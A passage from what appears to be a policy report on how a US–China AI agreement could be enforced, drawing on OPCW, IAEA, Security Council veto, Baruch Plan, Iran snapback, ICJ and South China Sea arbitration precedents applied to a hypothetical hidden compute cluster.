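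In June 2018, members of the OPCW decided that the Director-General could give expert help to any party trying to identify who had used chemical weapons on its territory. On 17 November 2026, Ukraine published an investigation, carried out with the OPCW's help, which concluded that a Russian drone had dropped a CS canister on Ukrainian troops in September 2024. Quell (2026), in *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*, reported that it was the first investigation to connect the gas to the Russian military. Part of the evidence was a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel.

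Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* that the OPCW said Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards. Russia's envoy replied that the 79-page report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct channel. In July 2026, the same envoy told the Executive Council that Ukrainian forces had used munitions filled with chloropicrin, a choking agent, on 6 January and 17 April, RIA Novosti reported.

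The report from Kyiv is more useful than an accusation alone, because outside laboratories confirmed the chemical and outside experts reviewed how Ukraine had handled the samples. But the finding of guilt is still one warring side's judgment of the other. The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia* reports that on 25 November, 34 countries and the European Union asked for the "identification of perpetrators through the mechanisms of the OPCW". The request implies that the OPCW had not yet named any perpetrators itself.

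Russia has lost its place on the OPCW's Executive Council, whose 41 members serve two-year terms. In November 2023 it received 65 votes, one short of the 66 it needed, and Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine took the three Eastern European seats. It has lost every year since, with 56 votes in 2024 and 51 in 2025. On 24 November 2026 it received 46, against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026).

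These results should not be read as a verdict on tear gas, because Lithuania's foreign ministry attributed the first defeat to the invasion of Ukraine as well as to breaches of the Convention, and that defeat came a year before the OPCW's first report from the Ukrainian front. But without a seat, Russia cannot vote when the Executive Council decides whether to stop a challenge inspection or recommend a penalty. After the 2026 vote, its envoy complained that countries with shared military and political commitments now held more than a third of the seats, according to TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc* (2026). Decisions of substance need 28 of the Council's 41 votes, so any 14 members acting together can block one.

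The OPCW could go further without the Security Council. The Conference could suspend Russia's rights by a two-thirds vote if the Executive Council recommended it. If the 46 states that supported Russia's candidacy all voted against suspension, it would need 92 votes to pass. Poland got 117 votes for a seat, so suspension has some chance, although some of the states that preferred Poland would surely hesitate to strip Russia of its vote.

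The OPCW could also send inspectors into Russia for a challenge inspection, but neither Britain after Salisbury nor Ukraine has asked for one. A request would be risky because finding nothing would give Russia a diplomatic success. Russia could also refuse the inspectors entry, which would itself be a breach, but the OPCW could not punish it beyond the penalties it already has.

### Vetoes on behalf of an ally

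Russia has protected Syria more directly than it has protected itself. In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created a Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify who was using chemical weapons in the Syrian war. The Mechanism blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and the Islamic State group for two. Its mandate would expire unless the Council voted to renew it.

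Russia vetoed an extension of the investigative mechanism's mandate on 24 October 2017, two days before the investigators reported that the Syrian government was responsible for the sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia objected to their methods, including their failure to visit the town. It vetoed two more drafts on 16 and 17 November, the last of which would have extended the mandate by only 30 days. Eleven members supported each of the first two drafts and twelve supported the third, but the mechanism closed after the final veto.

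The OPCW's members restored some of the power to investigate responsibility for chemical attacks at The Hague, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 the Conference voted by 82 to 24 to let the secretariat identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Its new Investigation and Identification Team concluded in 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah in 2017, and it later blamed the government for other attacks. In April 2021 the Conference voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office. The organisation had never before imposed this penalty on a member.

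In *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, Wasil (2024) applies this case to AI. The OPCW could establish a violation and suspend a member's privileges, but stricter enforcement stalled in the Security Council because Russia supported Syria. Wasil treats this as a limit of inspectorates, but the case also shows that investigations can continue despite vetoes. The team was still producing findings in 2026, when Ukraine (2026) welcomed its fifth report, on an attack at Kafr Zeita. Assad's government never accepted the findings, and real cooperation began only after rebels overthrew it in December 2024.

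The Security Council did not act on the nuclear case against Syria, although nobody cast a veto. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. Syria cleared the site, allowed inspectors one visit in 2008 and then refused further access. In May 2011 the IAEA's Director General concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. On 9 June the Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against. Russia argued that a building that no longer existed could not threaten international peace. The Council discussed the report behind closed doors in July but took no vote. Counting vetoes therefore understates their effect, because governments seldom propose a resolution they know will fail.

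In North Korea's case, Russia ended the monitoring of sanctions it had itself voted for. From 2009 a panel of experts reported to the Council on how states were carrying out the sanctions. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's annual renewal, with 13 members in favour and China abstaining, and the panel shut down at the end of April. Russia had wanted an end date for the sanctions. The panel had also been looking into reports that North Korea was shipping arms to Russia for use in Ukraine, so Russia was protecting its own conduct as well as its partner's. The veto led to a debate in the General Assembly, as every veto has since 2022, but the debate did not bring the panel back.

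In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up a Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the old panel's work. Its first report, in May 2025, dealt with military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The veto did not affect the sanctions the team monitors, which are still legally binding on every UN member. The new team consists of the United States and ten of its allies and close partners, whereas the old panel included experts from Russia and China, which made its published findings harder to dismiss as one side's case.

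A US–China agreement on AI could not use this remedy. If a veto ended its inspectorate and America's allies set up a replacement, Beijing would regard the new body as a front for American intelligence, and Washington would view a group assembled by China in much the same way.

### AUKUS and the safeguards of the nuclear powers

China has used the IAEA's Board to contest an American plan. The United States and Britain will help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines under the AUKUS partnership, announced in September 2021. The reactors will run on weapons-grade uranium, and Australia, as a state without nuclear weapons, has accepted the standard safeguards agreement. Paragraph 14 of that agreement lets a state withdraw material from inspection for a military use that the NPT does not forbid, such as propelling a submarine, once it has made an arrangement with the agency. No state had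 ever used this exception.

China argued that sending weapons-grade uranium to such a state would be proliferation, and that the exception does not cover transfers between states. From November 2021 it repeatedly had the subject placed on the Board's agenda. It also proposed a special committee, open to every member of the agency, so that the Director General's staff and the three partners would not settle the arrangement among themselves. The partners answered that the reactors would arrive as sealed units, that Australia would not enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, and that paragraph 14 was written for this situation. In September 2022 China submitted a critical resolution to the agency's General Conference but withdrew it for lack of support.

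China got a public hearing and regular debates, but in the first four years the Board made no finding against anyone. Neither side could veto a vote in Vienna, so China failed for lack of votes. The dispute was over what the treaty allows, since the partners had announced the plan themselves and the facts were not in question. The Board had no ready way to settle that dispute over the objection of either camp. An AI agreement would have the same problem whenever a new kind of chip or training method appeared that its drafters had not foreseen.

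The IAEA also has almost no record of judging the United States or China themselves. Under their voluntary agreements, the five nuclear-weapon states list the civilian facilities they are willing to open, and the agency chooses which to inspect. The American list includes hundreds of facilities, of which inspectors visit only a few, while China's is much shorter. Each government leaves out what it considers important to national security and can remove a facility from its list. The agency can say whether nuclear material stayed in peaceful use at the facilities it selected, but it draws no conclusion about the country as a whole.

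Governments designed these agreements largely to reassure states such as West Germany and Japan, which worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. They do that reasonably well, but they would be useless for detecting cheating, because the NPT does not limit what these five may produce. If an AI agreement copied them, B in the earlier example could keep its cluster of 100,000 H100s off the list without breaking any rule.

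### What decided the outcomes

| Case | Were the facts established? | Did a multilateral body declare a breach? | What followed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Ukraine, biological weapons, 2022 | No independent inquiry | No | Nothing |
| Russia, Salisbury, 2018 | The chemical, but not the user | No, though Britain and its allies did | Expulsions, national sanctions, new controls on Novichok |
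| Russia, tear gas in Ukraine | The chemical; only Ukraine's own report names the user | No | Calls for further investigation |
| Syria, chemical weapons | Yes, including the user | Yes | Loss of voting rights |
| Syria, suspected reactor | To a "very likely" standard | Yes | Nothing |
| North Korea, sanctions monitoring | Yes, until the panel closed | Sanctions already in force | Monitoring by eleven countries |
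| AUKUS | Not in dispute | No | Debate |

Whether fact-finding continued depended mostly on who had given the inspectors their mandate. Vetoes closed two bodies, the Syria mechanism and the North Korea panel, and both had been created by Council resolutions with expiry dates. The OPCW's secretariat and the IAEA's inspectors work under treaties, and no veto has interrupted them. This suggests that the two powers should write an AI inspectorate's mandate into their agreement, with no renewal vote in the Council.

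The absence of a veto would not be enough to produce a verdict. The two bodies that declared a breach were both dealing with Syria, a small state with few remaining allies. In Russia's case, the OPCW has so far gone no further than laboratory results, even though it has 193 members and Russia has no veto there. This is partly because the OPCW team that names perpetrators covers only Syria. But it took 82 votes to create that team, and Russia's opponents have not assembled a similar majority to extend its mandate. China and the United States each have more trading partners to lose than Russia had in 2018. If either were the accused, many governments would probably abstain, as 34 did over Syria and ten did over the biological weapons complaint.

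## Can the veto be removed or bypassed?

In 1946, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, tried and failed to abolish the veto over the punishment of nuclear violators. Any permanent member could also block a change to the UN Charter itself, because under Article 108 an amendment takes effect only if all five ratify it. Since 1946, governments have mostly looked for ways around the veto.

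### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission, consisting of the Security Council's members and Canada, to propose ways of keeping atomic energy peaceful. In Washington, a committee under Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson and a panel led by David Lilienthal drafted a plan for an international authority that would own or manage the dangerous parts of the atomic industry. They left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, added it.

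In a speech to the commission on 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch asked governments to fix penalties in advance for five offences: having or using a bomb illegally, having or separating bomb material, seizing one of the authority's plants, interfering with its work, and running dangerous projects without its licence. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. He acknowledged that the Charter allowed punishment only if all five permanent members concurred. He asked them to give up this veto for atomic energy only, saying "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements."

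Baruch's reason was the short time between a violation and a bomb. A country starting from nothing might need several years. But once the authority had built plants around the world, a government that seized one could have a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He thought that left too little time for a long debate about the response. In the hypothetical case described earlier, a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish a forbidden training run in about five weeks, so his argument is stronger for AI than it was for the bomb.

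American officials disagreed about how much the veto mattered. In a letter that the State Department later published, Admiral William Leahy advised Baruch to leave punishment to a majority vote in the Security Council. Secretary of State James Byrnes did not think abolishing the veto was all-important, according to TIME's *Atomic Diplomacy*. Henry Wallace, commerce secretary until Truman dismissed him that September, called the question "irrelevant" in a letter quoted in *Wallace Again*, and wanted the negotiators to concentrate on the order in which controls would begin.

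### Inspection and punishment

By late December, the commission's working committee had agreed on all the general findings and recommendations except two passages, though the Soviet delegate had declined to take part. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) sets out both passages. The first, a Mexican amendment, denied every government a veto over the authority's day-to-day duties and any power to obstruct inspection. The second said that once the treaty had defined the crimes and penalties, no "legal right, by veto or otherwise" would protect a wilful violator from the consequences. The drafters reasoned that enforcement would be worthless if a state could sign voluntarily and then use its veto to cancel the penalties.

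On 30 December the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, gave way on inspection, telling the commission that control bodies should follow their own rules and decide by majority "in appropriate cases". He would not accept the clause on punishment. The commission adopted the whole report that afternoon by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). China, whose Nationalist government then held the UN seat, voted in favour. So in 1946 both the United States and the Chinese government of the day were willing to give up the veto over punishment for atomic violations.

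There was less enthusiasm for Baruch's approach than the 10–0 vote suggests. Earlier that month, according to TIME, only Australia and Brazil had supported his demand for an immediate showdown, and Britain, Canada and the Netherlands had privately said they disliked American inflexibility.

Gromyko told the Security Council his objections on 14 February 1947 (UN Security Council, *Hundred and Sixth Meeting*, 1947). He agreed that violators must be punished, with sanctions if necessary, but only under Article 27 of the Charter and with the unanimity of the five permanent members. A rule suspending that unanimity, he argued, would assume that the great powers were the likely violators and would spread suspicion among them. He also called the American proposals one-sided because they aimed at a monopoly for one country and put off banning the bomb until a full control system was in place. The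 American delegate, Warren Austin, welcomed the agreement on punishment. He thought it left a narrower legal question of whether safeguards could be enforced within the Charter without relying on the Security Council alone.

Colombia's delegate answered Gromyko eleven days later, in the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Twelfth Meeting* (1947). He said that if an accused state or its protector could block a punishment alone, the system would work only against the countries least likely to build a bomb. His prediction was accurate for the referrals the IAEA later made. He suggested that the five powers might renounce the veto on atomic questions, or that a new treaty could give an authority sufficient powers of its own. Australia's delegate defended both clauses but admitted that nobody had worked out how to apply them.

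The Soviet objection also had a practical basis that Gromyko did not mention in his legal argument. In 1946 most UN members sided with the United States, so without the veto the Soviet Union expected to lose every vote. The United States could give up its veto because it did not expect to need it, though it cast many vetoes in later decades. An American or Chinese government deciding whether to accept majority judgment on AI would presumably also consider which side had the majority.

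The veto was not the only cause of the Baruch Plan's failure, and may not have been the main one. In December 1946, Kihss called it the one major point of difference, but the two sides also disagreed about what should happen first. A Soviet draft treaty would have banned atomic weapons at once, giving states three months from its entry into force to destroy their stocks and six months to pass laws punishing violators. Gromyko was still defending that order in June 1948, when he called the American plan a scheme for an atomic trust under US control, according to the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). In October 1946, a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its policies without any outside control. The U.S. Department of Energy's historians consider the plan dead by early 1947, and the Soviet Union tested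 its first bomb in August 1949.

### Would punishment have meant war?

Acheson thought Baruch had led the United States into an insoluble problem. *Memorandum of Conversation*, by John Ross, an adviser to the American delegation, records Acheson telling him on 2 November 1946 that the Soviet Union was the only violator Americans worried about. If it broke the treaty, Acheson said, the world would divide almost at once into two blocs of roughly equal strength and go to war, with or without a veto. No marshal or sheriff could automatically enforce the law against a state of that size. He therefore considered talk of enforcement "paper talk" and thought what mattered was whether governments would act. TIME similarly argued that December that a state prepared to commit a major violation would probably refuse its punishment too.

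American diplomats had used the same reasoning to defend the veto itself. Senator Tom Connally argued in the UN's early debates that a Council decision against a permanent member's determined opposition would mean war. On this view, the veto reflects the permanent members' power, which a treaty abolishing the veto would not change.

Acheson was right that no voting rule can force a nuclear-armed great power to submit. His argument is weaker against penalties short of war. A binding Council decision would require every UN member to stop selling certain goods to the violator, and governments that dislike confrontation might obey it even if they would ignore a request from the accuser. He also saw some use in a treaty that "would help a little", so long as the government did not mislead Americans about what the treaty could do. In the AI case, an order to stop supplying B with advanced chips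 would be a serious penalty short of war, but B could veto it.

### How snapback reverses the veto

Resolution 2231 of July 2015, which endorsed the nuclear deal with Iran, reversed the effect of the veto. Sanctions on Iran were to end, but Western governments expected Russia or China to veto any attempt to restore them if Iran cheated. The resolution therefore required the Council to vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. If that vote failed, the sanctions would return, so any permanent member could restore them with a veto. Similarly, World Trade Organization panel rulings stand unless every member agrees to reject them.

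Britain, France and Germany used the rule in 2025.

| Step in Resolution 2231 | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|
| A participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" | Britain, France and Germany sent the notice on 28 August |
| If no member proposes a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within ten days, the Council's president must do so | South Korea, which held the presidency in September, put the draft forward |
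| The Council votes within 30 days of the notice | On 19 September four members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained |
| If no such resolution passes, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich time after the thirtieth day | They returned as 27 September ended |

Before sending the notice, the three European governments had offered to postpone it if Iran resumed talks with the United States, let inspectors back in and accounted for its highly enriched uranium. On 26 September Russia and China proposed extending the 2015 arrangements by six months to allow more time for diplomacy. That draft also failed by four votes to nine, with two abstentions. Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported the two drafts, and each draft needed nine votes, so neither failed because of a veto. If five more members had supported them, France, Britain or the United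 States could still have vetoed them.

The restored sanctions included asset freezes, an arms embargo and a ban on uranium enrichment. Russia and China argued that the notice was invalid because the Europeans had not finished the deal's dispute procedure and had broken the deal by keeping sanctions they had promised to lift. The Europeans answered that they had started that procedure in January 2020 and that Iran had not returned to compliance. On 18 October 2025, the day Resolution 2231 was due to expire, Iran, Russia and China jointly declared that the resolution and its restrictions had ended.

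Snapback therefore restored the sanctions in law, but not the cooperation that had made the earlier sanctions effective. Russia and China later vetoed the panel meant to monitor them. The rule removed the veto from one decision, but every later decision about carrying it out could still be vetoed, and each government still chose whether to search ships or freeze accounts.

An automatic rule works only if governments agree on who may trigger it, and an earlier attempt to restore the sanctions failed because they did not. In August 2020 the United States notified the Council that Iran was in breach. It had left the deal two years before, but argued that Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, including Britain, France and Germany, and the Council's president declined to act. In September the Trump administration announced that the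 sanctions were back, but almost no other government treated them as in force, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

### Could snapback bind a permanent member?

Nothing in the Charter clearly prevents the Council from applying a snapback mechanism like Iran's to a permanent member. The Council would have to adopt the penalties before any dispute, while the country that might later face them was still willing to vote for them. In Iran's case, snapback could restore sanctions from earlier resolutions, but there are no UN sanctions on the United States or China to restore. Both would have to vote for a resolution that set out sanctions against each of them and suspended those sanctions for as long as they complied.

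If A and B had adopted such a resolution along with their AI agreement, A could notify the Council of B's undeclared cluster, and B could not use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning. B or the Council's president would propose a draft to keep the sanctions suspended, and A would veto it. A could also veto any attempt by B to repeal the arrangement. Leaving the AI agreement would not free B either, because Council decisions bind all UN members regardless of which treaties they belong to.

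The timing would need to change. Thirty days is slightly less than the five weeks the cluster would need to finish the training run at a third of full speed. Sanctions would arrive a few days before the end of a run that began on the day of the notice, but if the run had begun a week earlier, they would arrive after it ended. The two governments could agree on a shorter deadline, but they would then have less time to discover an honest mistake.

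It is harder to see why either government would agree. Russia and China accepted the snapback rule in 2015, when it could be used only against Iran, was to expire after ten years, and protected some contracts signed before any snapback. A mutual version would give each government's main rival a means of punishing it. In return, each would gain the same power over its rival, which might be worth having for a government that expected to comply but doubted its rival would.

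The main difficulty is false accusations. Under Resolution 2231, a participant's belief that another had violated the deal was enough to start the snapback process, so under a mutual version either government could trigger sanctions on the other even if it was innocent. The two could first require a finding by the inspectorate's policy organ, perhaps by a two-thirds vote. That would protect the accused from a baseless charge, but it would also make the accused depend on the votes of other governments, which Gromyko refused to accept in 1946. Neither Washington nor Beijing has shown any sign of accepting it either. In a crisis, many countries that trade heavily with both would also be tempted to reject the sanctions, as Russia and China did with those on Iran. A snapback rule would be more credible against smaller parties to an AI agreement, because Washington and Beijing could bind them without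 giving up anything themselves.

### The duty to abstain

Article 27(3) of the Charter already requires a party to a dispute to abstain from decisions under Chapter VI. The rule is a compromise that Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin reached at Yalta in February 1945. The Soviet Union had wanted a veto over everything, while Britain and the United States thought that no state should vote on its own disputes. They agreed that a permanent member that is party to a dispute would abstain when the Council recommends a settlement but keep its veto when the Council uses force or sanctions.

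Council members followed the rule for a while. In 1947 Britain did not vote on its own complaint that Albania was responsible for mines that had damaged British warships in the Corfu Channel. In 1960 Argentina did not vote on its complaint that Israeli agents had abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Buenos Aires. This is usually cited as the last clear case of a party following the rule. Since then parties to disputes have generally voted, and other members have rarely objected.

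Permanent members have several ways of avoiding the Charter's rule that a party to a dispute must abstain. They can call the matter a "situation" rather than a "dispute", deny being a party to it, or argue that the draft resolution falls under Chapter VII, where the rule does not apply. Britain made the Chapter VII argument in April 1982, when Panama said it should abstain on a draft demanding Argentina's withdrawal from the Falkland Islands. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a draft condemning its invasion of Ukraine. Norway's delegate said that Russia should have abstained in the spirit of the Charter, but the veto stood. If members tried to settle by vote whether the duty to abstain applied, the permanent members could claim a veto over that question too. The four powers that sponsored the San Francisco conference declared in 1945 that deciding whether a matter is procedural is itself subject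 to the veto.

In the AI case, A could ask the Council to recommend that B open the cluster to inspectors, or that both take the matter to the International Court of Justice. If the Council applied Article 27(3), A and B would both have to abstain as parties to the dispute, so B could not veto the request. Nine of the other thirteen members would have to vote for it, and a friend of B could still veto it. Russia could do so if B were China, and Britain or France could if B were the United States. The Soviet Union did this for Albania in March 1947, when it vetoed a draft blaming Albania for the mines while Britain, the complainant, stayed out of the vote.

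Even a successful vote would normally produce only a recommendation. Rejecting an inspection that nine other governments had called reasonable might still embarrass B. But A could not use the duty to abstain to obtain an order closing the cluster, because such an order would require a decision under Chapter VII, on which B may vote.

### The General Assembly's emergency procedure

In 1950 Acheson, by then secretary of state, proposed taking some security questions to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. North Korea had invaded the South that June, and the Council could respond only because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. The Soviet delegate returned in August and began blocking decisions. According to TIME's *Of Blood & Ink*, the American plan would let the Assembly meet in emergency session on 24 hours' notice if a veto stopped the Council from acting against an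 aggressor. A UN patrol would report independently from places where conflict threatened, and each member would keep some troops ready for UN service. One delegate who supported the proposal said the veto had paralysed efforts to control atomic energy, according to a UN record of the debate.

The General Assembly adopted Resolution 377, known as Uniting for Peace, in November 1950 by 52 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions. It applies where there appears to be a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and the Council has failed to act because its permanent members disagree. The Assembly may then recommend collective measures, including armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Nine Council members or a majority of UN members can call an emergency session, and no permanent member can veto the call.

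The Assembly soon used its new role against China. After Chinese troops entered the Korean War and a Soviet veto blocked the Council, the Assembly found in February 1951 that the government in Beijing had engaged in aggression. In May it recommended that every state stop shipping arms, atomic materials, oil and other strategic goods to China and North Korea. The Beijing government did not then hold China's UN seat, so it had no vote on either resolution. Many Western countries and their allies applied the embargo, but the Soviet bloc did not, and China fought on until the armistice of July 1953.

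The two crises of late 1956 show that the effect of an Assembly resolution depends heavily on who backs it. Britain and France had joined Israel in attacking Egypt over the Suez Canal, and they vetoed the Council's attempts to stop them. The Council then called an emergency session of the Assembly despite their votes against it, and the Assembly demanded a ceasefire. Britain and France halted within days and withdrew by the end of the year. In the same weeks Soviet troops crushed the uprising in Hungary, and the Soviet Union ignored another emergency session's call for them to leave.

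The difference was American pressure. Washington refused to support the pound while Britain was losing reserves, and British ministers could not continue for long without that help. Nobody had comparable leverage over Moscow. Hungary is the closer comparison for an AI dispute, because neither the United States nor China would have a more powerful ally to pressure it.

Later sessions followed the same pattern. In March 2022, after Russia vetoed the Council's draft on Ukraine, 141 states voted to demand that Russia withdraw, but it did not. In December 2023, after an American veto, 153 states voted to demand a humanitarian ceasefire in Gaza, and the war continued. The International Court of Justice set out the legal limit in 1962, advising that only the Security Council can order coercive action.

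In the AI case, the Assembly could hear the inspectors within a day or two of a veto. By a two-thirds majority, it could declare that B had broken the agreement and recommend that states stop selling B advanced chips and the machines that make them. That recommendation might matter if a few key suppliers followed it. TSMC and ASML, which Brundage identified as bottlenecks in the chip supply chain, are based in Taiwan and the Netherlands. Taiwan has no UN seat, and both governments would decide for themselves whether to follow the recommendation. Such an embargo would probably hurt China more than the United States, because American firms design most advanced AI chips and China has long depended on imports.

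A would first have to persuade most governments that an undeclared data centre threatens the peace. This would be harder than making the case about an invasion, because B would describe the matter as a filing failure. Many states would prefer to abstain, as 35 did even in the March 2022 vote on the invasion of Ukraine. Resolution 377 also would not oblige B to let anyone into the data centre.

### A debate after every veto

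On 26 April 2022, two months after Russia's veto on Ukraine, the General Assembly adopted Resolution 76/262 without a vote. Liechtenstein led the proposal, and the United States, Britain and France co-sponsored it. The resolution requires the Assembly's president to call a debate within ten working days of any veto, unless the Assembly is already meeting in emergency session on the same situation. The Assembly invites the Council to send a report on the veto beforehand, and the state that cast it may speak first. The resolution does not require that state to attend or the Assembly to adopt anything.

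The first debate took place in June 2022, after Russia and China vetoed new sanctions on North Korea over its missile tests. China had to defend its vote before the whole UN membership and argued that more sanctions would not solve the problem. The sanctions still did not pass. Later debates have produced explanations and criticism.

If B vetoed an order to shut the cluster, a debate on the veto would follow within about two weeks, and B could either explain its vote there or decline to speak. A could use the debate to publish the inspectors' evidence and prepare support for an emergency session. B could use it to publish its own account, and if that account convinced other governments, A would gain nothing from the debate.

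The rule applies only when someone casts a veto. No debate would follow if A's draft fell short of nine votes, as Russia's biological weapons draft did in 2022, or if nobody proposed a draft, as happened with Syria's suspected reactor. A government that wanted a public accounting would therefore have to bring a resolution to a vote knowing that B would veto it, and it would need eight other members to vote with it against B.

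## Could a court or tribunal judge the dispute?

An international court can decide whether a state broke a treaty, and no government votes on its judgment. It can hear a dispute between two states only if both have consented. A General Assembly debate can embarrass a state that has cast a veto, but it cannot settle whether that state broke a treaty.

### Consent to the International Court of Justice

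The International Court of Justice (ICJ), often called the World Court, is the UN's main court. Every UN member is a party to its Statute, but one member cannot sue another there unless both have consented to the Court's jurisdiction, as the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and the "World Court"* explains. A state can consent by signing a special agreement to submit one dispute, or by joining a treaty with a clause that sends disputes about it to the Court. It can also file a standing declaration that accepts the Court's jurisdiction over disputes with any other state that has done the same.

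In 2024, 74 states had declarations in force accepting the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, according to the United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*. Neither the United States nor China was among them. The United States filed a declaration in 1946 and gave notice ending it in 1985. China's Nationalist government also filed one in 1946, but in December 1972, a year after taking over the country's UN seat, the government in Beijing told the UN that it did not recognise the declaration. France ended its declaration in 1974, and Russia has never made one.

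Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that still accepts the Court's general jurisdiction, and it has excluded disputes about nuclear weapons. In 2014 the Marshall Islands sued nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, because the other six states, including the United States and China, had not consented to the Court's jurisdiction. The Court dismissed all three cases in 2016 without ruling on disarmament. Four months later Britain added its exclusion, which applies unless all the other nuclear-weapon states in the NPT have consented to the Court's jurisdiction and are parties to the case.

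The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Rejects 'Compulsory' World Court Jurisdiction* (1985) reported that when Washington ended its declaration, it said it would still go to the Court where both sides agreed or a treaty required it. Washington has since narrowed the treaty route. In March 2005, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice withdrew the United States from a protocol that gave the Court jurisdiction over consular disputes, a year after the Court ruled for Mexico in a case about Mexicans on American death rows. The United States and China joined the Genocide Convention with reservations to the clause that would have let other parties sue them at the Court. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds both, allows parties to take a dispute to the Court only "by mutual consent".

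The General Assembly can ask the Court for an advisory opinion without the consent of the states concerned. The opinion would not be binding, and the Court might decline to give one. In 1923 its predecessor refused to advise on a dispute between Finland and Soviet Russia over Eastern Carelia, because Russia would not take part and the answer depended on contested facts. The present Court has been more willing to answer, as it did in 2019 on Britain's rule over the Chagos Islands, but most of the facts there were in public archives. A question about what B's chips were doing would be more like the Eastern Carelia case, because the answer would depend on contested facts.

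### Nicaragua v. United States

In April 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States for arming the Contra rebels and mining its harbours, relying on the 1946 declaration in which the United States had accepted the Court's jurisdiction. Three days before Nicaragua filed, Secretary of State George Shultz had written to the UN to exclude disputes with Central American states, with immediate effect. But the United States had promised in the declaration to give six months' notice before ending it, and the Court held it to that promise. In November 1984 the Court found by 15 votes to 1 that it had jurisdiction. The United States stopped taking part in the case in January 1985 and gave notice that October that it was ending its declaration. The case continued without it, because the Court's jurisdiction depends on whether a state had consented on the day the case was filed.

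On 27 June 1986 the Court ruled that the United States had used force unlawfully, intervened in Nicaragua's affairs and owed compensation. Under Article 94(2) of the UN Charter, if the loser does not carry out a judgment, the winner may go to the Security Council, which may recommend or order measures. Nicaragua went to the Council twice. The United States vetoed the draft resolutions on 31 July and 28 October, each time with eleven members in favour and three abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Meetings conducted by the Security Council in 1986*. France, Britain and Thailand abstained in July, according to the German journal *Vereinte Nationen* (1987). The October draft followed a formal request under Article 94 and called for "full and immediate compliance" with the judgment.

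An American delegate told the UN Security Council that October that his country had never consented to the case, so Article 94 could not apply. He also reminded members that President Reagan had just signed a law authorising aid to the rebels. A party to a dispute must abstain from Council votes under Chapter VI, but Article 94 is in Chapter XIV, so this rule did not clearly bar the American veto. On 3 November the General Assembly called for compliance, again without effect. The United States paid nothing, and in 1991 a new Nicaraguan government dropped its claim.

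Nicaragua could not enforce its final judgment from the International Court of Justice against the United States, even with eleven votes in the Security Council. The same would happen to a judgment against the United States or China in an AI case if enforcement depended on the Council.

### The South China Sea arbitration

By joining the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, states accept compulsory arbitration of many disputes. China joined in 1996, but the United States never has. In January 2013 the Philippines began an arbitration over China's claims in the South China Sea. China refused to take part or to appoint an arbitrator, so the president of a separate law-of-the-sea tribunal appointed the remaining arbitrators. Under the convention, proceedings can continue without one of the parties.

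China argued that the case was about sovereignty over islands, which the convention does not cover, and about sea boundaries, which it had excluded from arbitration in 2006. The arbitrators decided in October 2015 that they could hear part of the case. On 12 July 2016 they ruled unanimously that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources within its "nine-dash line", which encloses most of the sea. They also found that China had interfered unlawfully with Philippine fishing and oil exploration and had badly damaged coral reefs by building artificial islands. China declared the award null and void but remained in the convention, which has no body that could enforce the award.

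The arbitrators established many facts without China's help, using satellite images, historical surveys and their own experts on reefs and navigation. They would not rule on a standoff between Chinese and Philippine vessels at Second Thomas Shoal, because China had excluded disputes about military activities. They did rule on the island-building, partly because Chinese officials had publicly described it as civilian. If an AI treaty had a similar exclusion, B could stop a case about its hidden cluster by calling the cluster military, unless it had already told the inspectorate that the chips were for a ministry or a company.

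Philippine fishermen regained some access to Scarborough Shoal in late 2016, after a new president, Rodrigo Duterte, had declined to press the award and sought better relations with Beijing. The award may have strengthened his position in talks with China, but China allowed the access without accepting the award.

### How the trade system removed the loser's veto

China and the United States have both accepted binding judgment in one field, trade. Under the system that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO), a ruling took effect only if every member agreed, so the losing government could block it. Since 1995, the WTO has used "reverse consensus", under which a ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

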